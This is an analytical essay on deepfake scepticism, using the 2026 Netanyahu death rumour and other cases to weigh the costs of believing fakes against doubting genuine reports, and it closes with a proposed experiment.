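In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, a rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) traces how Netanyahu's attempts to disprove the rumour became part of it.

On 12 March, Netanyahu gave a televised press briefing. People shared a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and said that AI had made the video. Clearer copies showed five fingers. Nilsson-Julien (2026) explains in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* that light on Netanyahu's hand looked distorted in low-quality copies.

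On 15 March he posted a video from a café near Jerusalem in which he joked about the rumour and held up both hands to show his fingers. Sceptics then objected that his coffee should have spilled and that a receipt was dated 2024, though the date was 2026. Iran's Tasnim News Agency called the video fake, citing an AI detector, and Grok, the chatbot on X, gave contradictory answers.

Two days later, Netanyahu appeared in another video with Mike Huckabee, the American ambassador. Grok called this one "satirical AI-generated content", according to All Israel News' *The AI wars*. Huckabee replied that he should know, because he was there.

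The doubters had some reason to be suspicious. An apparently AI-made video of Netanyahu lying on rubble was circulating, and so was a fake screenshot in which his office seemed to say it was trying to contact him. Software did not settle the question. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of manipulation in the café video, but researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from the videos they analysed.

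Someone who thinks such a video is equally likely to appear whether Netanyahu is alive or dead will learn nothing from it or from more videos like it. Better evidence came from people outside his office. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in Netanyahu's video to footage of the café from September 2025. A forger would have needed the café's cooperation as well as a good AI model.

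BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, wrote that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. That may be true of the most vocal accounts, but nobody seems to have measured whether belief fell. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms in nine days, but that count presumably includes posts denying it. People who were convinced by the café video also had little reason to post about it.

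Schiff and colleagues write that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

In early 2026, days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video emerged of an earlier encounter between him and Department of Homeland Security agents. Poynter (2026) reports that many people insisted the genuine video was AI-generated, and journalists had to spend time responding to them. Unlike a prime minister, who can keep appearing in public, Pretti could no longer confirm what had happened.

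Most people also cannot check claims constantly. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) quotes its researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who calls verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and says not everyone is able to do it. People who doubt everything but lack the time to check will usually either believe whatever suits them or ignore the news.

### Comparing the two mistakes

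Hany Farid, who co-founded GetReal, says in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast* that the hardest part of building a detector is making sure it rarely calls real things fake. People soon ignore a detector that makes this mistake too often, as they ignore car alarms. A reader who rejects everything never believes a fake, but makes the same mistake with every true report.

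Suppose a reader sees 100 reports, of which 10 are fake, and rejecting a true report does 1 unit of harm. The best policy then depends on how much harm believing a fake does. In the table, the reader who sorts reports rejects 6 of the 10 fakes and 18 of the 90 true reports.

| Policy | Total cost if believing a fake costs 5 | Total cost if believing a fake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 50 | 500 |
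| Reject everything | 90 | 90 |
| Sort the reports | 38 | 218 |

Sorting is the best policy when believing a fake does between 3 and 18 times as much harm as missing a true report. Below that range it is better to believe everything, and above it to reject everything. The range is narrower for readers who sort less well. For someone who judges both real and fake reports correctly only 57% of the time, about what people manage with deepfake videos, sorting is best only if a fake does between about 7 and 12 times as much harm. This strengthens the case for the strict response, because rejecting everything becomes the best policy at about 12 times the harm instead of 18.

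The share of reports that are fake matters just as much. If half were fake, rejecting everything would be better than believing everything whenever believing a fake did more harm than missing a truth. But *Echoes of Doubt* cites research suggesting that people encounter misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, so rejecting all ordinary news is probably a mistake.

Doubt makes more sense when a fake could do serious harm and checking is easy. A lawyer working with Farid on a sensitive case received a call that seemed to come from Farid's number and used a clone of his voice. The lawyer became suspicious and phoned Farid, who knew nothing about the call. They then agreed on a code word for the rest of the case. Checking one suspicious call was much less burdensome than distrusting every call would have been.

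The calculation leaves out two things. First, missing a true report often harms other people. A voter who ignores a real scandal loses almost nothing, because one vote rarely matters, but the politician escapes punishment if millions of voters do the same. Readers who consider only the harm to themselves will therefore doubt too much.

Second, Cavedon-Taylor's point that a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it has some experimental support. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Some of the Americans saw an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. Such videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. Avoiding such clips therefore protects people better than watching and disbelieving them, which is another point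 in favour of the strict response.

### Suspending judgement

Defenders of general doubt can object that much of this criticism confuses suspending judgement about a video with thinking that it is false. Someone who suspends judgement keeps whatever opinion they had before, just as uninformative evidence should leave the odds unchanged. On this view, people who declared Netanyahu dead were not following the strict response, which required them to ignore the six-fingered frame and the rumour as well as his videos. A consistent doubter also ignores a politician's claim that a recording is fake, because that claim is online content too.

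Suspending judgement is different from disbelief, but it protects a guilty politician almost as well. Suppose voters think there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe. A genuine video with a likelihood ratio of 20 should raise that to 83%. If voters think the video is fake and part of a smear, they might lower their estimate to 10%. If they suspend judgement, they stay at 20%, and the politician still avoids most of the damage. Suspending judgement also protects an innocent politician from a fabricated video, so whether it helps overall again depends on how common fakes are.

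The experiments suggest that people only partly separate the two attitudes. In the last of the five experiments by Schiff and colleagues, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark. The figure was 36% after a statement that created uncertainty and 35% after one that rallied supporters. More people also chose the middle answer, as expected if some were suspending judgement. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant fall in belief, but support for the politician rose in most of them. A denial can apparently help a politician without changing many people's minds about the facts.

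Grohmann and colleagues asked participants to rate the genuine clips from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided. After the false deepfake claim, the average rating was 4.12 for one politician and 5.21 for the other. The first average looks like suspended judgement, and the second leans towards disbelief. But an average near 4 could also come from a split between participants who were sure the clip was real and others who were sure it was fake.

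There is less evidence that a false denial makes people distrust the media as a whole. Schiff and colleagues found that denials had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues found no significant difference between a denial and an apology. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media less, but they may have distrusted it already. These experiments tested one denial at a time, and hearing denials for years could have a larger effect.

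### Testing doubt as a policy

A second trial with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), ended in October 2025. It examines whether information about deepfakes changes how much news people read and whether they subscribe. Its results would help show where doubtful readers turn for news, but not whether their beliefs become more accurate.

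A better test would randomly assign people to four groups. One would get no advice, one a general warning about fakes, one an instruction to suspend judgement about anything easy to fake, and one an instruction to check the source. For several weeks, all four groups would receive a mix of true and fabricated reports about people and companies they did not already know. Some true reports would come with a false denial and others with no response. Fakes would make up 5% of the reports for half of the participants and 50% for the rest.

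Participants would rate how likely each report was to be true, from 0 to 100%, and could separately say that they had no idea. They would also make small bets on some reports, so that they would lose money both for believing a false report and for doubting a true one. Researchers should ask how likely the report's claim is before and after showing the report. Someone who suspends judgement should give roughly the same answer both times, while someone who disbelieves the report should give a lower answer the second time.

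Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 1,570 people in each, or about 12,600 in all. If people told to suspend judgement lost less money than those told to check the source, even when only 5% of reports were fake, that would be strong evidence for suspending judgement. If they did better only when half the reports were fake, the advice would suit feeds with unusually many fakes but not ordinary news. If the general warning lowered belief in true and false reports equally, without reducing people's losses, schools and platforms should stop giving such warnings and teach people how to check a source instead.
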